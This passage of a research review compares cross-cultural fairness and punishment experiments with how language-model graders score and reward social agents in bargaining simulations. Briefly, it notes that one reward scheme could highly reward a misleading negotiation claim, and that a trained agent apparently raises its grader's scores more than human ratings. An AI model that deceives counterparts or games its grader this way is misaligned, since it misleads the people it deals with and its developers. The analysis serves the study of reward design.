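| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Participants in Muscat and Boston contributed similar amounts when nobody could punish. With punishment, contributions nearly doubled in Boston but did not change in Muscat. Across the 16 cities, contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common (a rank correlation of −0.90). Antisocial punishment may not fully explain the difference, because participants in the cities that later used it most were already contributing less in the first round, before anyone had experienced punishment.

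Differences between cities in how harshly students punished freeloaders were only weakly significant (*p* = 0.059), while differences in antisocial punishment were very large. A grader that rewards an agent for punishing freeloaders would therefore be applying a norm that is fairly widely shared across all 16 cities. It would be harder to grade an agent that gave 5 tokens and then paid to punish someone who gave 20.

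Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is the likely motive in most cities, since students who had just been punished were more likely to punish high contributors in the next round. They also list other possible motives, such as resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad, and suspicion of anyone who seems too generous. Some of the punishment may have been well meant. If two players each gave 10 and one punished the other, this counts as antisocial under the definition. The punisher may have wanted both to give more, but a transcript of the moves wouldn't show whether that was the motive.

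The researchers compared punishment in each country with two measures of the wider society. One came from the World Values Survey, in which residents say how justified it is to evade taxes, claim benefits dishonestly or dodge fares. The other was an index of the rule of law, covering courts, police and contract enforcement. Students in countries where people condemned cheating more strongly punished freeloaders more and high contributors less. Students in countries with a stronger rule of law also punished high contributors less, but their punishment of freeloaders did not differ significantly.

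The experiment recorded what students did but didn't ask them what they thought was right, so it doesn't show that people in Muscat or Athens approve of punishing generous people. A grader that marked down antisocial punishment everywhere would clash with common behavior in some cities, but its grades might still match what most residents there think is right.

### Inequality from luck and from merit

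In all the games so far, nobody had earned the money. Most real divisions follow some work, and people who would split a windfall equally may think that the better worker should get more. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), a team of economists at the Norwegian School of Economics, tested this with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The polling company Gallup recruited nationally representative samples, usually of about 1,000 people per country. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2026.

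Each participant acted as a *spectator*, an outsider who decides how to divide money between two other people. The two were real workers from an online labor market who had done the same job. One had received $6 and the other nothing, with the amounts adjusted for local prices. The spectator could leave the split unchanged, move $1.50 to the worker with nothing, or give each worker $3. The spectator's position is the closest to a grader's in these experiments because the decision cost the spectator nothing.

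The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three versions. In the *luck* version, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the *merit* version, the more productive worker had earned it. In the *efficiency* version, a lottery had again decided, but half of any money the spectator took from the richer worker was lost, so an equal split left each worker with $2.

With *x* and *y* as the workers' final incomes, the inequality that a spectator chose is

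$$e = \frac{|x - y|}{x + y}$$

This measure equals 1 if the spectator changes nothing, 0.5 after the partial transfer and 0 after an equal split. In an early draft of the results, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) estimate that average inequality was 0.259 higher in the merit version than in the luck version. Making redistribution wasteful raised it by only 0.050. People across the world cared far more about why one worker had more than about how much money a transfer would destroy.

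In the draft, spectators' choices varied more across countries when inequality came from luck than when it came from merit. Spectators in Norway left the least luck-based inequality in place, and those in China left the most. Canada and the Netherlands were close to Norway, while Vietnam and India were close to China. The gap between the luck and merit versions, which shows how much the cause of inequality mattered, was smallest in India and China and largest in Canada and Australia.

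#### Three views of fair inequality

The researchers use these choices to estimate how many people in each country hold each of three views. *Egalitarians* think neither luck nor merit justifies unequal pay. *Meritocrats* accept inequality that comes from merit but not from luck. *Libertarians* accept both, as long as nobody broke the rules. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) explains that the estimates need only two numbers: the shares of spectators who accept some inequality in the luck version, *L*, and in the merit version, *M*.

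$$\text{libertarians} = L \qquad \text{meritocrats} = M - L \qquad \text{egalitarians} = 1 - M$$

Suppose 40 percent of a country's spectators accept inequality in the luck version and 75 percent in the merit version. The country then has 40 percent libertarians, 35 percent meritocrats and 25 percent egalitarians. Each spectator saw only one version, so the method can't identify which view any one person holds. It also assumes that nobody accepts unequal pay from a lottery but rejects unequal pay for better work.

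Graders with these views would score the same behavior differently. Suppose two agents share a task, and one receives most of the payment and keeps it. A libertarian grader has no objection, and an egalitarian grader marks the agent down. A meritocratic grader needs to know whether the agent did more of the work, and has to guess if the transcript doesn't include that. People's guesses lean toward luck, since Almås and colleagues find that people around the world believe luck contributes more than merit to inequality.

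The 2025 paper finds the meritocratic view most often in Western countries, but finds substantial support for the other two views in many countries. The draft's rankings don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western countries either. Egypt, Turkey and Jordan are among the ten countries where the cause of the inequality made the most difference, just ahead of the United States.

The order of closely ranked countries probably shouldn't be given much weight. In an earlier experiment by the same team, which *Attitudes to inequality* summarizes, merit raised the inequality spectators accepted by about 20 points in the United States and 15 in Norway, but the order is reversed in the 60-country draft. The earlier experiment also found similar shares of meritocrats in both countries. The main difference was that the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians.

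#### Inequality and inaction in China

AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published study, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. They may consider such gains fair, or they may prefer not to interfere. A spectator would change nothing in either case, so this response alone doesn't show which reason they had.

Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) tested this alternative with students at elite universities in China and France, varying how unequal the two workers' pay was at the start. The Chinese students left the starting division unchanged more often than the French students, whether it was very unequal or fairly equal. This pattern fits a reluctance to make an active choice better than it fits a taste for inequality. Elite students may not resemble the Chinese public, so the question remains open for the national sample.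 If reluctance does explain much of the result, a grader that approved of lottery-based pay as "the Chinese view" would be reflecting people's unwillingness to interfere rather than their beliefs about fairness.

### How much people within one society differ

Societies in these studies differ greatly, but people within the same society differ more wherever the researchers measured both. Henrich and colleagues split the variation in people's punishment thresholds into variation between populations and variation within them. The share between populations would be 100 percent if everyone in each population had the same threshold, and zero if all populations had the same average.

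| Measure | Variation between populations |
|---|---|
| Lowest offer a responder accepts | 34.4% |
| Lowest offer an observer leaves unpunished | 38.2% |
| Highest offer a responder accepts | 17% |

For comparison, group membership accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in offers in the first round. A person's society therefore predicts what they will punish better than what they will offer, but most of the variation in punishment still lies within populations. Adding age, sex, schooling, income, wealth and household size to the analysis raised the explained share only from 34.4 to 41.5 percent for responders' lowest acceptable offers, and from 38.2 to 41 percent for observers.

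Even the variation between populations may not reflect differences between whole societies. For the third-party game, the researchers usually recruited from only one to three communities per population, so differences between villages of the same ethnic group could be mistaken for differences between ethnic groups. The previous section gave examples of how large these village differences can be.

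The student experiments give a less direct comparison. Herrmann and colleagues predicted each group's later contributions from how much it gave in the first round and how its members punished, which explained 60 percent of the variation between groups. Adding the city raised this to 67 percent. The city mattered more than this increase suggests, because part of its influence was already present in how the group started and punished. Still, groups that started and punished alike tended to end up with similar contributions, even in different cities. Zurich and St. Gallen, the only two cities in the same country, also had similar average contributions with punishment, at 16.2 and 16.7 tokens.

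The 2020 draft doesn't report how much of the variation in spectators' choices is between countries, but a made-up example shows why the share could be small. Suppose 30 percent of people in one country and 70 percent in another leave a lottery winner's pay unchanged, while everyone else splits it equally. If each choice is scored as 1 or 0 and the two countries are weighted equally, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance between the two averages is 0.04, or 16 percent of the total. The two countries have opposite majorities, yet a grader that applied each country's majority view would still disagree with 30 percent of the people there.

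## How a model's judgment becomes an agent's reward

The people in these experiments brought their own norms. Published grader designs differ greatly in how much of the norm they state rather than leave to the model.

### A single judgment, step by step

Kwon and colleagues introduced the idea of using a prompted language model as the reward function. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as the grader. The prompt had the four parts already described (task, objective, episode and question). In the ultimatum game, their agent played the responder, and the episode was a proposed split and the agent's reply.

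A short program called a parser searched GPT-3's answer for "Yes" or "No" and converted it into a reward. If the parser found neither, training skipped the episode.

A norm can enter at every step from the prompt to the training, sometimes without anyone choosing it.

| Step | How a norm can enter |
|---|---|
| Task description | The same split may look different as a gift, a wage or a sale. |
| User's objective | The user states a norm, or gives examples that imply one. |
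| Account of the episode | The text may omit facts that a norm depends on, such as who earned the money. |
| Question | "Was this fair?" and "Was this sensible?" call for different standards. |
| Model's answer | The model fills in whatever the other parts leave open. |
| Parser | A mild objection and a severe one both become 0. |
| Training | The reward covers only the player in training, so the other player's conduct may go ungraded. |

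Few people could name the exact percentage, such as 32.4, below which they would refuse an offer. The researchers therefore never stated a user's threshold in the prompt, although the objective is the obvious place to state a norm. They conveyed the threshold with ten splits, each labeled to show whether the responder's reply was desirable, or with one labeled split and a short explanation.

A user's examples don't fully determine which offers the model should refuse. Suppose the highest offer refused in the examples is 25 percent and the lowest accepted is 40. Any threshold in between fits, and the model has to apply one. A single example fits a much wider range of thresholds, and when Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation that accompanied it, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32 points on average. GPT-3's mistakes might have shown which threshold it used instead, but the paper reports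 only how often it was wrong.

### Three tests of the method

The researchers measured how often GPT-3's rewards matched the user's true objective and how often the trained agent behaved as the user wanted. In two of the tasks, they compared GPT-3 with a small supervised model that learned from the same examples. In the third, they compared GPT-3 prompted with an objective to GPT-3 prompted without one.

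| Task | Correct rewards, GPT-3 | Correct rewards, baseline | Correct agent behavior, GPT-3 | Correct agent behavior, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

The users in the ultimatum game were a student, a wealthier person, someone who insists on an equal split, and two people with thresholds in dollars. GPT-3 and the supervised model both did well with ten examples. GPT-3 did better when there was only one, because it could use the written explanation and the supervised model couldn't.

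Deal or No Deal is a longer negotiation in which the agent, Alice, and a fixed partner, Bob, divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. Each player could earn at most 10 points. When the objective was a "competitive" bargaining style, Alice finished about 3 points ahead of Bob on average, and when it was "push-over", she finished about 3 points behind. The same grader could therefore produce a hard or a soft bargainer, depending on three examples in the prompt.

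Ten people then each chose a negotiating style for their own agent, and even this small group did not agree on how an agent should bargain. Four wanted something accommodating, such as polite or considerate, four wanted something tougher, such as stubborn or ambitious, and two wanted a versatile negotiator. Each person labeled three sample negotiations and explained the labels. The researchers trained one agent on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. People then rated how well each agent matched their chosen style on a scale from 1 to 5. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56.

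These results show that a developer can specify a norm and have a language model apply it fairly accurately. The user always supplied the norm in the ultimatum game and the negotiation, so those experiments didn't test which norm the model would apply by default.

#### Naming a norm without defining it

The matrix games come closest to testing a default. In these games, two players each choose one of two actions, giving four possible outcomes. In the game Chicken, the players' payoffs are (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0). The researchers named an objective, gave no examples, and asked GPT-3 which outcomes satisfied it.

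| Objective | Outcomes that satisfy it in Chicken |
|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) |
| Equality | (2, 2), (0, 0) |
| Rawlsian fairness: the worse-off player gets as much as possible | (2, 2) |
| Pareto-optimality: no one can gain without someone losing | (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) |

All four objectives are reasonable definitions of a good outcome, but they conflict on three of the four cells. Under equality, even an outcome where both players get nothing counts as good. When an objective is given as a single word, the model also has to supply the definition. GPT-3 defined three of the objectives correctly but got Rawlsian fairness only partly right, describing it as the least a player could get against an opponent who maximizes their own reward.

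When the prompt included no objective, GPT-3 was asked only which options the players should select. Its answers matched the four objectives about as often as random guesses would, and it often invented payoffs or reasoned incoherently. It seems to have had no stable default in these games. Current models are far more capable, so this result is a poor guide to what they would do.

### A rubric for whole conversations

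Many later systems score whole conversations against a general rubric instead of asking a user for a standard. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used rubric for a simulated world in which two characters pursue goals hidden from each other. One character might want to buy a chair for $80 while the other wants to sell it for $90. Language models or people play the characters for up to 20 turns, and GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, then scores each character on seven dimensions. The overall score is the average of the seven scores.

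The table gives the range of each dimension and the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores when models played the characters. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement on who did better, and 0 would mean no agreement.

| Dimension | Range | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 |
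| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 |

Three of the dimensions bear on fairness. For social rules, the prompt has GPT-4 evaluate "whether the agent violates any moral rules or laws". For relationship, GPT-4 evaluates whether the interactions "help preserve or enhance their personal relations", along with any effect on status or reputation. For financial benefit, it evaluates whether the interactions "contribute towards financial and material benefits".

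#### Whose rules?

None of this wording names a country, community or legal system, and the characters' profiles list age, occupation, personality and values but not nationality. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues define social rules more broadly, to include norms and rituals, and give speaking loudly in a library as an example of a violation. But the prompt mentions only moral rules and laws, so GPT-4 must judge for itself whether a stingy division breaks one.

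The rubric's wording also changes as others adopt it. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) describes the same dimension as adherence to "social norms and legal regulations", which could cover more behavior but still doesn't specify whose norms and regulations apply.

The instructions for human raters reveal more because they include sample ratings. In one, a rater gives −8 to a character who took more than his fair share when dividing possessions. The instructions call this a bad rating because −10 means a felony. In another, a rater deducts a little because a character kept negotiating after the other had offered him pizza and dessert. The instructions treat this as correct because the character's behavior was a minor breach of politeness. So the researchers did take positions on fairness and bargaining, and someone from a place where people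 expect to keep haggling might reject the one on bargaining.

The size of these deductions matters because the rubric adds them to the other scores. Suppose two characters divide ten items and each wants as many as possible. The scores below are made up but fit the rubric's ranges, and the other three dimensions are the same in both cases.

| Dimension | Takes 5 items | Takes 8 items |
|---|---|---|
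| Goal completion | 5 | 8 |
| Financial and material benefits | 2 | 4 |
| Relationship | 1 | −2 |
| Social rules | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 8 | 9 |

Taking eight items scores higher. To reverse the order, the grader would have to deduct more than 2 points for unfairness, and the −8 rejected in the instructions would be more than enough. In practice, deductions were rare. The four models that Zhou and colleagues tested averaged between −0.07 and −0.11 on social rules. The social rules score also can't go above zero, so an unusually generous division gets no extra points for it.

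An agent that enforces a norm does even worse under the rubric. If it refuses 30 out of 100, it gains no money, probably misses its goal and may damage the relationship, and it earns no credit on any dimension for rejecting an unfair offer. The same is true of an observer who pays to punish someone else for being stingy, as most Gusii and Maragoli observers did. The rubric is likely to favor accepting the 30 unless the character's private goal includes holding out for a fair share.

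#### The people behind the human scores

Zhou and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted 43 of 235 applicants, turning away those whose ratings correlated poorly with the researchers' own. Two members of the team also checked whether applicants' written reasons followed the guidelines. Two of the accepted raters then scored each conversation. This screening is a sensible way to get careful work, but it also excludes people who read the guidelines correctly and hold a different norm. The description of the recruitment doesn't include the raters' countries.

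Agreement between GPT-4 and this selected group was strongest for goals, money and relationships. It was weak for social rules, the one dimension that explicitly covers norms, and GPT-4 also tended to be more lenient than the human judges there. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 can stand in for human judges on some dimensions, with caution.

### From evaluation to training

A benchmark score becomes a reward as soon as someone trains on it. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) took that step by using GPT-4's ratings as a training signal. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu and colleagues then gave each utterance its own reward. Once a conversation is over, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, rates how much each of the agent's utterances contributed to the result. The reward for utterance *t* is the score for the whole conversation, *G*, multiplied by that contribution, *A*, which lies between 0 and 1:

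$$r_t = G \times A_t$$

If a conversation scores 8 for goal completion and an utterance has a contribution of 0.5, the utterance earns 4. The researchers repeat this for other dimensions, rescale the results and average them. They considered all seven dimensions but kept only three:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{3}\left(r_t^{\text{relationship}} + r_t^{\text{knowledge}} + r_t^{\text{goal}}\right)$$

Yu and colleagues dropped social rules and financial benefit from the reward but kept relationship and knowledge because they helped agents achieve their goals. Goal completion therefore determined which other values counted. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o, when rating an utterance's contribution, to consider how critical it was, "not the quality of the utterance itself". They note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better outcome. Under these instructions, such a claim could earn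 a high reward.

The agent learns from a reward model that predicts these ratings from the conversation so far, and reward models can add biases of their own. On the benchmark's hardest scenarios, the agent's goal score was 7.81, compared with 6.76 for a model that only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. Its financial score rose from 0.56 to 1.16 and its score for keeping secrets fell from 0 to −0.26, although neither was part of the reward.

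The social-rules score stayed at −0.06, so leaving rules out of the reward did not visibly lower it. But GPT-4o hardly ever deducted anything on this dimension, so the score is not a sensitive measure of unfairness. In two of three further runs, where the researchers weighted the three rewards unequally, the score across the full set of scenarios fell to about −0.3.

#### How human raters saw the improvement

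Four internal annotators, three men and one woman, checked these results. They rated five conversations separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a score for each. Two of them rated each test conversation without knowing which training method had produced which agent. They scored only goal completion, so their ratings can't show whether GPT-4o's view of relationships or social rules matches anyone's.

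| Training method | Goal score, GPT-4o | Goal score, annotators |
|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-π* | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Utterance rewards, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Utterance rewards, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The annotators ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-4o but saw a smaller improvement. Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 and the annotators' by 0.09. Some of what the agent learned may raise GPT-4o's scores more than people's. Length might be part of the reason, since the trained agent wrote about twice as many words per utterance as the imitation model.

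The four annotators separately rated the contribution of each utterance in 20 conversations. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77 and with one another's at 0.72 to 0.93. GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs, but four colleagues who have settled on a common reading of the guidelines can't represent the range of human norms.

### Scoring every participant

The agent's reward in *Sotopia-RL* depends on its own results. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single model play every participant in a conversation. At the end, GPT-5 scored each participant on all seven Sotopia criteria, and the combined score became that participant's reward. Social rules and financial benefit are therefore part of the reward again, and the model learns from both sides of each bargain.

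The trained model became noticeably more willing to compromise. In one example, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for apples and a buyer wants to pay $1.50. The model, playing the seller, offers $1.80 if the buyer purchases in bulk. In another, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises the other character a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. No one had instructed the model to compromise. Jiang and colleagues explain that GPT-5 gives partial credit when each side gets some of what it wants, so a compromise can bring a higher reward than a standoff.

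The scoring scale clearly introduces a norm here. An agent that seeks compromise isn't neutral between fairness norms, though many people would welcome one. If one side opens with an outrageous demand, meeting in the middle favors that side, and a person who values firmness might prefer no deal. GPT-5 also scored the comparisons between the trained model and its rivals, including new measures of compromise and empathy, so the reported gains depend on scores from the same model family that supplied the reward.

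The researchers added a filter because bad utterances could earn a high reward when the conversation happened to end well. GPT-5 checked each utterance, and those that failed got no reward. Reasons for failing included repeating the instructions and mixing several languages. Mixing languages was usually a sign that the small models in this study were malfunctioning, but it is an ordinary way for bilingual people to talk, so even a check for basic quality can contain a social norm.

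#### Rewards for progress at each turn

Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, reward progress within a conversation. An evaluator model scores how close the agent is to its goal, from 0 to 10, before and after each reply. If the score starts at *s* and changes by *g*, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{10-s}\right) \text{ if } g \ge 0, \qquad r = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{s}\right) \text{ if } g < 0$$

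A reply that raises the score from 4 to 7 gets a reward of 0.75, one that leaves it unchanged gets 0.5, and one that lowers it from 4 to 2 gets 0.25. The method multiplies this reward by a penalty for repetition. The formula has no term for the other person, so a reply that takes more of the money gets a higher reward as long as it brings the agent closer to its goal.

The evaluator can give different scores to nearly identical conversations. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several candidate replies and use the goal reward only if the candidates' scores differ enough. Otherwise they reward the reply for following the agent's plan. The plan has its own reward, and up to 2 points of it depend partly on a match with "human decision-making patterns". Like "moral rules or laws", this phrase doesn't specify whose patterns count. Hadza and Gusii observers, for example, would usually make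 opposite decisions about paying to punish a stingy divider.

### Agreement among graders

Developers often check a grader against other models, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Yu and colleagues found that their agent kept its lead under five different evaluators. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and compared its scores with GPT-5.2's on 100 negotiation dialogues. Dialogues that scored higher with one judge generally scored higher with the other.

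Such checks can rule out that an agent has merely learned one judge's quirks, but not that it has learned a norm all the judges share. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), which trains on the average verdict of a jury of models, acknowledges that averaging doesn't remove shared biases. It tests its method only on English-language benchmarks.

*Learning to Negotiate* also shows that a norm can enter the reward without going through the judge. In that system, a failed negotiation gets a reward of zero whatever the reason, which makes the behavior that led to the failure less likely in future. About 3 percent of the training conversations ended this way. If developers applied the same rule to the ultimatum game, an agent would learn to accept almost any offer, because every refusal would count as a failure.

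### Rewards without a grader

One way to avoid a model's judgment is to calculate the reward from the deal itself. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rewards an agent for its economic surplus, the value it gets out of a deal. The trained agent captured more than twice the surplus that much larger models did. Anyone can check this reward, but it is still based on the assumption that an agent bargains well when it gets more for its own side. Most people in the field experiments departed from such purely self-interested play.

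*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) also bases rewards only on outcomes, but in several of its games it compares each deal with a reference agreement for that scenario and role. Rewards change fastest near the reference, so the agent gains most by moving a weak deal past it. Whoever picks the reference decides what counts as a good deal. An offer of 30 percent would fall well short if the reference were an equal split, but it would be a success if the reference were the average Quichua offer of 25 percent.

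### A judge with a named norm

Designers can also keep the grader and tell it whose norm to apply. For *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) wrote 1,264 scenarios with a model's help, each set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. The agent talks to a character from that culture without being told the local norms. A judge model then scores the agent's behavior against the scenario's norms as −1, 0 or 1. The agent stores lessons from the conversation in a memory it can consult in later ones, but the score doesn't change the agent's parameters.

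Evaluators from each of the five cultures reviewed a sample of 100 scenarios. They rated 96 percent as culturally plausible and 90 percent as free of stereotypes, and most of the problems were in depictions of Japanese women. They did not review the norms, which Liu and colleagues took from existing collections of cultural customs and did not validate again. The norms are written down, though, so people from these cultures could read them and object.

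The norms include matters of etiquette, such as how to present a business card. A fairness norm would be harder to write down, because someone would have to turn a range of offers and refusals into a rule and then decide whose rule applies when a Quichua buyer bargains with an Achuar seller from the same village.

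## Experiments in which models judge unequal divisions

Researchers can find out which fairness norm a model applies when its prompt states none by showing it divisions that differ only in how unequal they are and noting where its verdict changes. Some experiments ask a model to judge a division between strangers, and others ask whether its own share is acceptable. In a third kind, the model makes the division itself, but its choice poorly predicts how it judges divisions made by others.

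### Punishing a stranger's division

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, put four language models and 1,017 people in the observer's position in a third-party punishment game. Two simulated players earn 30 points together, and one of them divides the points. The division ranges from an even split of 15 points each to a split of 20 for the divider and 10 for the recipient, who has to accept it. The observer has 10 points and can give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The recipient's earnings stay the same either way. Each observer judged 60 cases, one for each combination of the six divisions and ten amounts.

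The models were GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before answering. The researchers ran 1,017 copies of each model and gave each copy the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant.

People treated unfairness as a matter of degree. Their odds of punishing fell by about 63 percent for every 1.7 additional points the recipient received, and by about 55 percent for every 2.9 additional points they had to give up to punish. The models behaved more as if they were applying a rule. Their punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, a split that gives the recipient 47 percent of the points, and stayed about as high through 20:10.

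The price of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. This may be because points are worth nothing to a model, although people punished less as the price rose even when each point was worth only 0.01 yuan. Since grading is free, the jump at 16:14 matters more for a grader than how the models respond to price.

A grader with such a jump would also train an agent differently from a grader that judged by degree, as people did. If 16:14 and 20:10 get the same low score, an agent that keeps 20 points gains nothing by moving to 16. It has to reach an equal split before its reward improves. A grader that judged by degree would reward each step toward an equal split.

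#### How much more often the models punished

Liu and colleagues compare models with people using odds ratios. The odds of punishing are the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing, and the odds ratio is the model's odds divided by people's odds. The table's last column converts each ratio into the model's punishment rate for a case that half of people would punish.

| Model | Coefficient | Printed odds ratio | Model's rate if people punish 50% |
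|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.46 | 11.7 | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.55 | 34.8 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 44.9 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.33 | 8.4 | 89% by the ratio, almost 100% by the coefficient |

The odds ratio should equal *e* raised to the power of the coefficient. It does for three of the four models, but DeepSeek-V3's coefficient gives an odds ratio of about 91 million, while the printed ratio is 8.4, so one of the printed numbers must be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 was the most lenient model if the ratio is right, and the harshest if the coefficient is. The coefficient seems more believable, because a regression tends to produce such extreme values when a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

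A second experiment supports this finding. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a 60-case version of the task with five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 punished more consistently than any other model and largely ignored the price of punishing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also punished unequal divisions and left equal ones alone, but their overall punishment rates were close to people's. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rarely punished anyone, so not every model is strict. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the second is a less independent check.

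#### The effect of asking about emotion

In the main study by Liu and colleagues, every observer rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were before deciding, and the models had to give these ratings too. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the emotion question for the models and for part of a new group of people. Both the models and the people punished less without it. The question had a larger effect on three of the models than on people, but not on o3-mini.

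Some of the models' severity therefore comes from the procedure. For GPT-3.5, the question's extra effect was 4.46 on the scale of the table's coefficients, larger than the gap of 3.55 between GPT-3.5 and people in the main study. The follow-up used different people and different sums, so one number can't be subtracted from the other, but GPT-3.5 might not have been stricter than people without the question. For DeepSeek-R1, the extra effect was only 1.03, so most of its gap would remain. A developer who has a grader describe its reaction before scoring could plausibly make it harsher without intending to.

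#### Where the participants came from

The "humans" in Liu and colleagues' comparison group were 1,017 native Chinese speakers, with an average age of 24, recruited through the online platforms Pavlovia and Prolific. Other groups might have given a different benchmark, since willingness to punish a selfish divider varied widely in the field experiments. Belguise and colleagues found that students in China tended to leave divisions unchanged. If Liu and colleagues' participants shared that tendency, the models would look less severe compared with a group that intervenes more readily.

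When the researchers removed the personas, the models' patterns of emotion and punishment resembled the participants' less closely. The main results therefore come from models that had some help in matching this particular group, and a grader prompted without a persona would not have that help.

### Judging one's own share

Equality is easy to define when people divide points, but harder when they divide objects they value differently. Economists and computer scientists have developed several criteria for such cases. Suppose Mara and two other people divide a painting, a clock and three lamps. To Mara, the painting is worth $40, the clock $20 and each lamp $10, for a total of $90.

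- A division is *envy-free* for Mara if she values no one else's bundle more than her own.
- It is *proportional* if her bundle is worth at least a third of the total to her, or $30.
- It is *envy-free up to one good* (EF1) if removing a single item from the bundle of anyone she envies would end her envy.
- It is *proportional up to one good* (PROP1) if one more item from the others would bring her up to $30.
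- It gives her the *maximin share* (MMS) if she gets at least what she could guarantee herself by sorting the items into three bundles and taking the worst one. The most even sorting puts the painting in one bundle, the clock and a lamp in another, and two lamps in the last, so her maximin share is $20.

| Mara gets | The others get | Envy-free | Proportional | EF1 | MMS | PROP1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
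| Painting ($40) | Clock and lamp ($30); two lamps ($20) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clock and lamp ($30) | Painting ($40); two lamps ($20) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clock ($20) | Painting ($40); three lamps ($30) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lamp ($10) | Painting ($40); clock and two lamps ($40) | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A division satisfies a criterion overall if it satisfies it for each person, based on how that person values the items. EF1, PROP1 and MMS are weaker criteria that theorists introduced because an envy-free or proportional division often doesn't exist. For example, if two people both want a single ring, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other.

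*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used these criteria to compare models with 150 people from an earlier experiment. Each person played one of four pirates dividing ten items, and answered ten questions about whether their bundle was acceptable or they would swap it for another pirate's. The researchers counted keeping the bundle as judging it fair. For each model, they created 150 matched participants and gave them the same questions in the same order.

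The table shows how often people and five of the seven main models judged a bundle fair, grouped by the fairness criterion that the division satisfied. The researchers designed the EF1, PROP1 and MMS cases to fail the stricter standards from the participant's point of view.

| | Envy-free | Proportional | MMS | PROP1 | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 48% | 39% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
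| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 53% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4% |

Models and people ranked the criteria similarly, but most models distinguished between them far more sharply. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted every envy-free division and almost none of those that satisfied only a relaxation, which people accepted about 40 to 50 percent of the time. In Mara's case, it would probably keep the painting and reject the clock, while people would be divided about the clock. DeepSeek-70B was an exception, since none of its acceptance rates differed significantly from people's.

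#### Agreement with individual people

The models gave the same answer as the matched person in 55 to 67 percent of cases. No model could have reached 100 percent, because people who saw the same question often disagreed with each other. Agreement was highest when the bundle was very small or very large, which is also when people mostly agreed with each other. A model could therefore score high overall and still agree poorly with people on the cases where a grader's standard matters most.

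Larger and more advanced models did not match people's judgments more often. Phi-4-14B, the smallest model, matched them most often (67 percent), and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, matched them least often (55 percent). GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, matched them 61 percent of the time.

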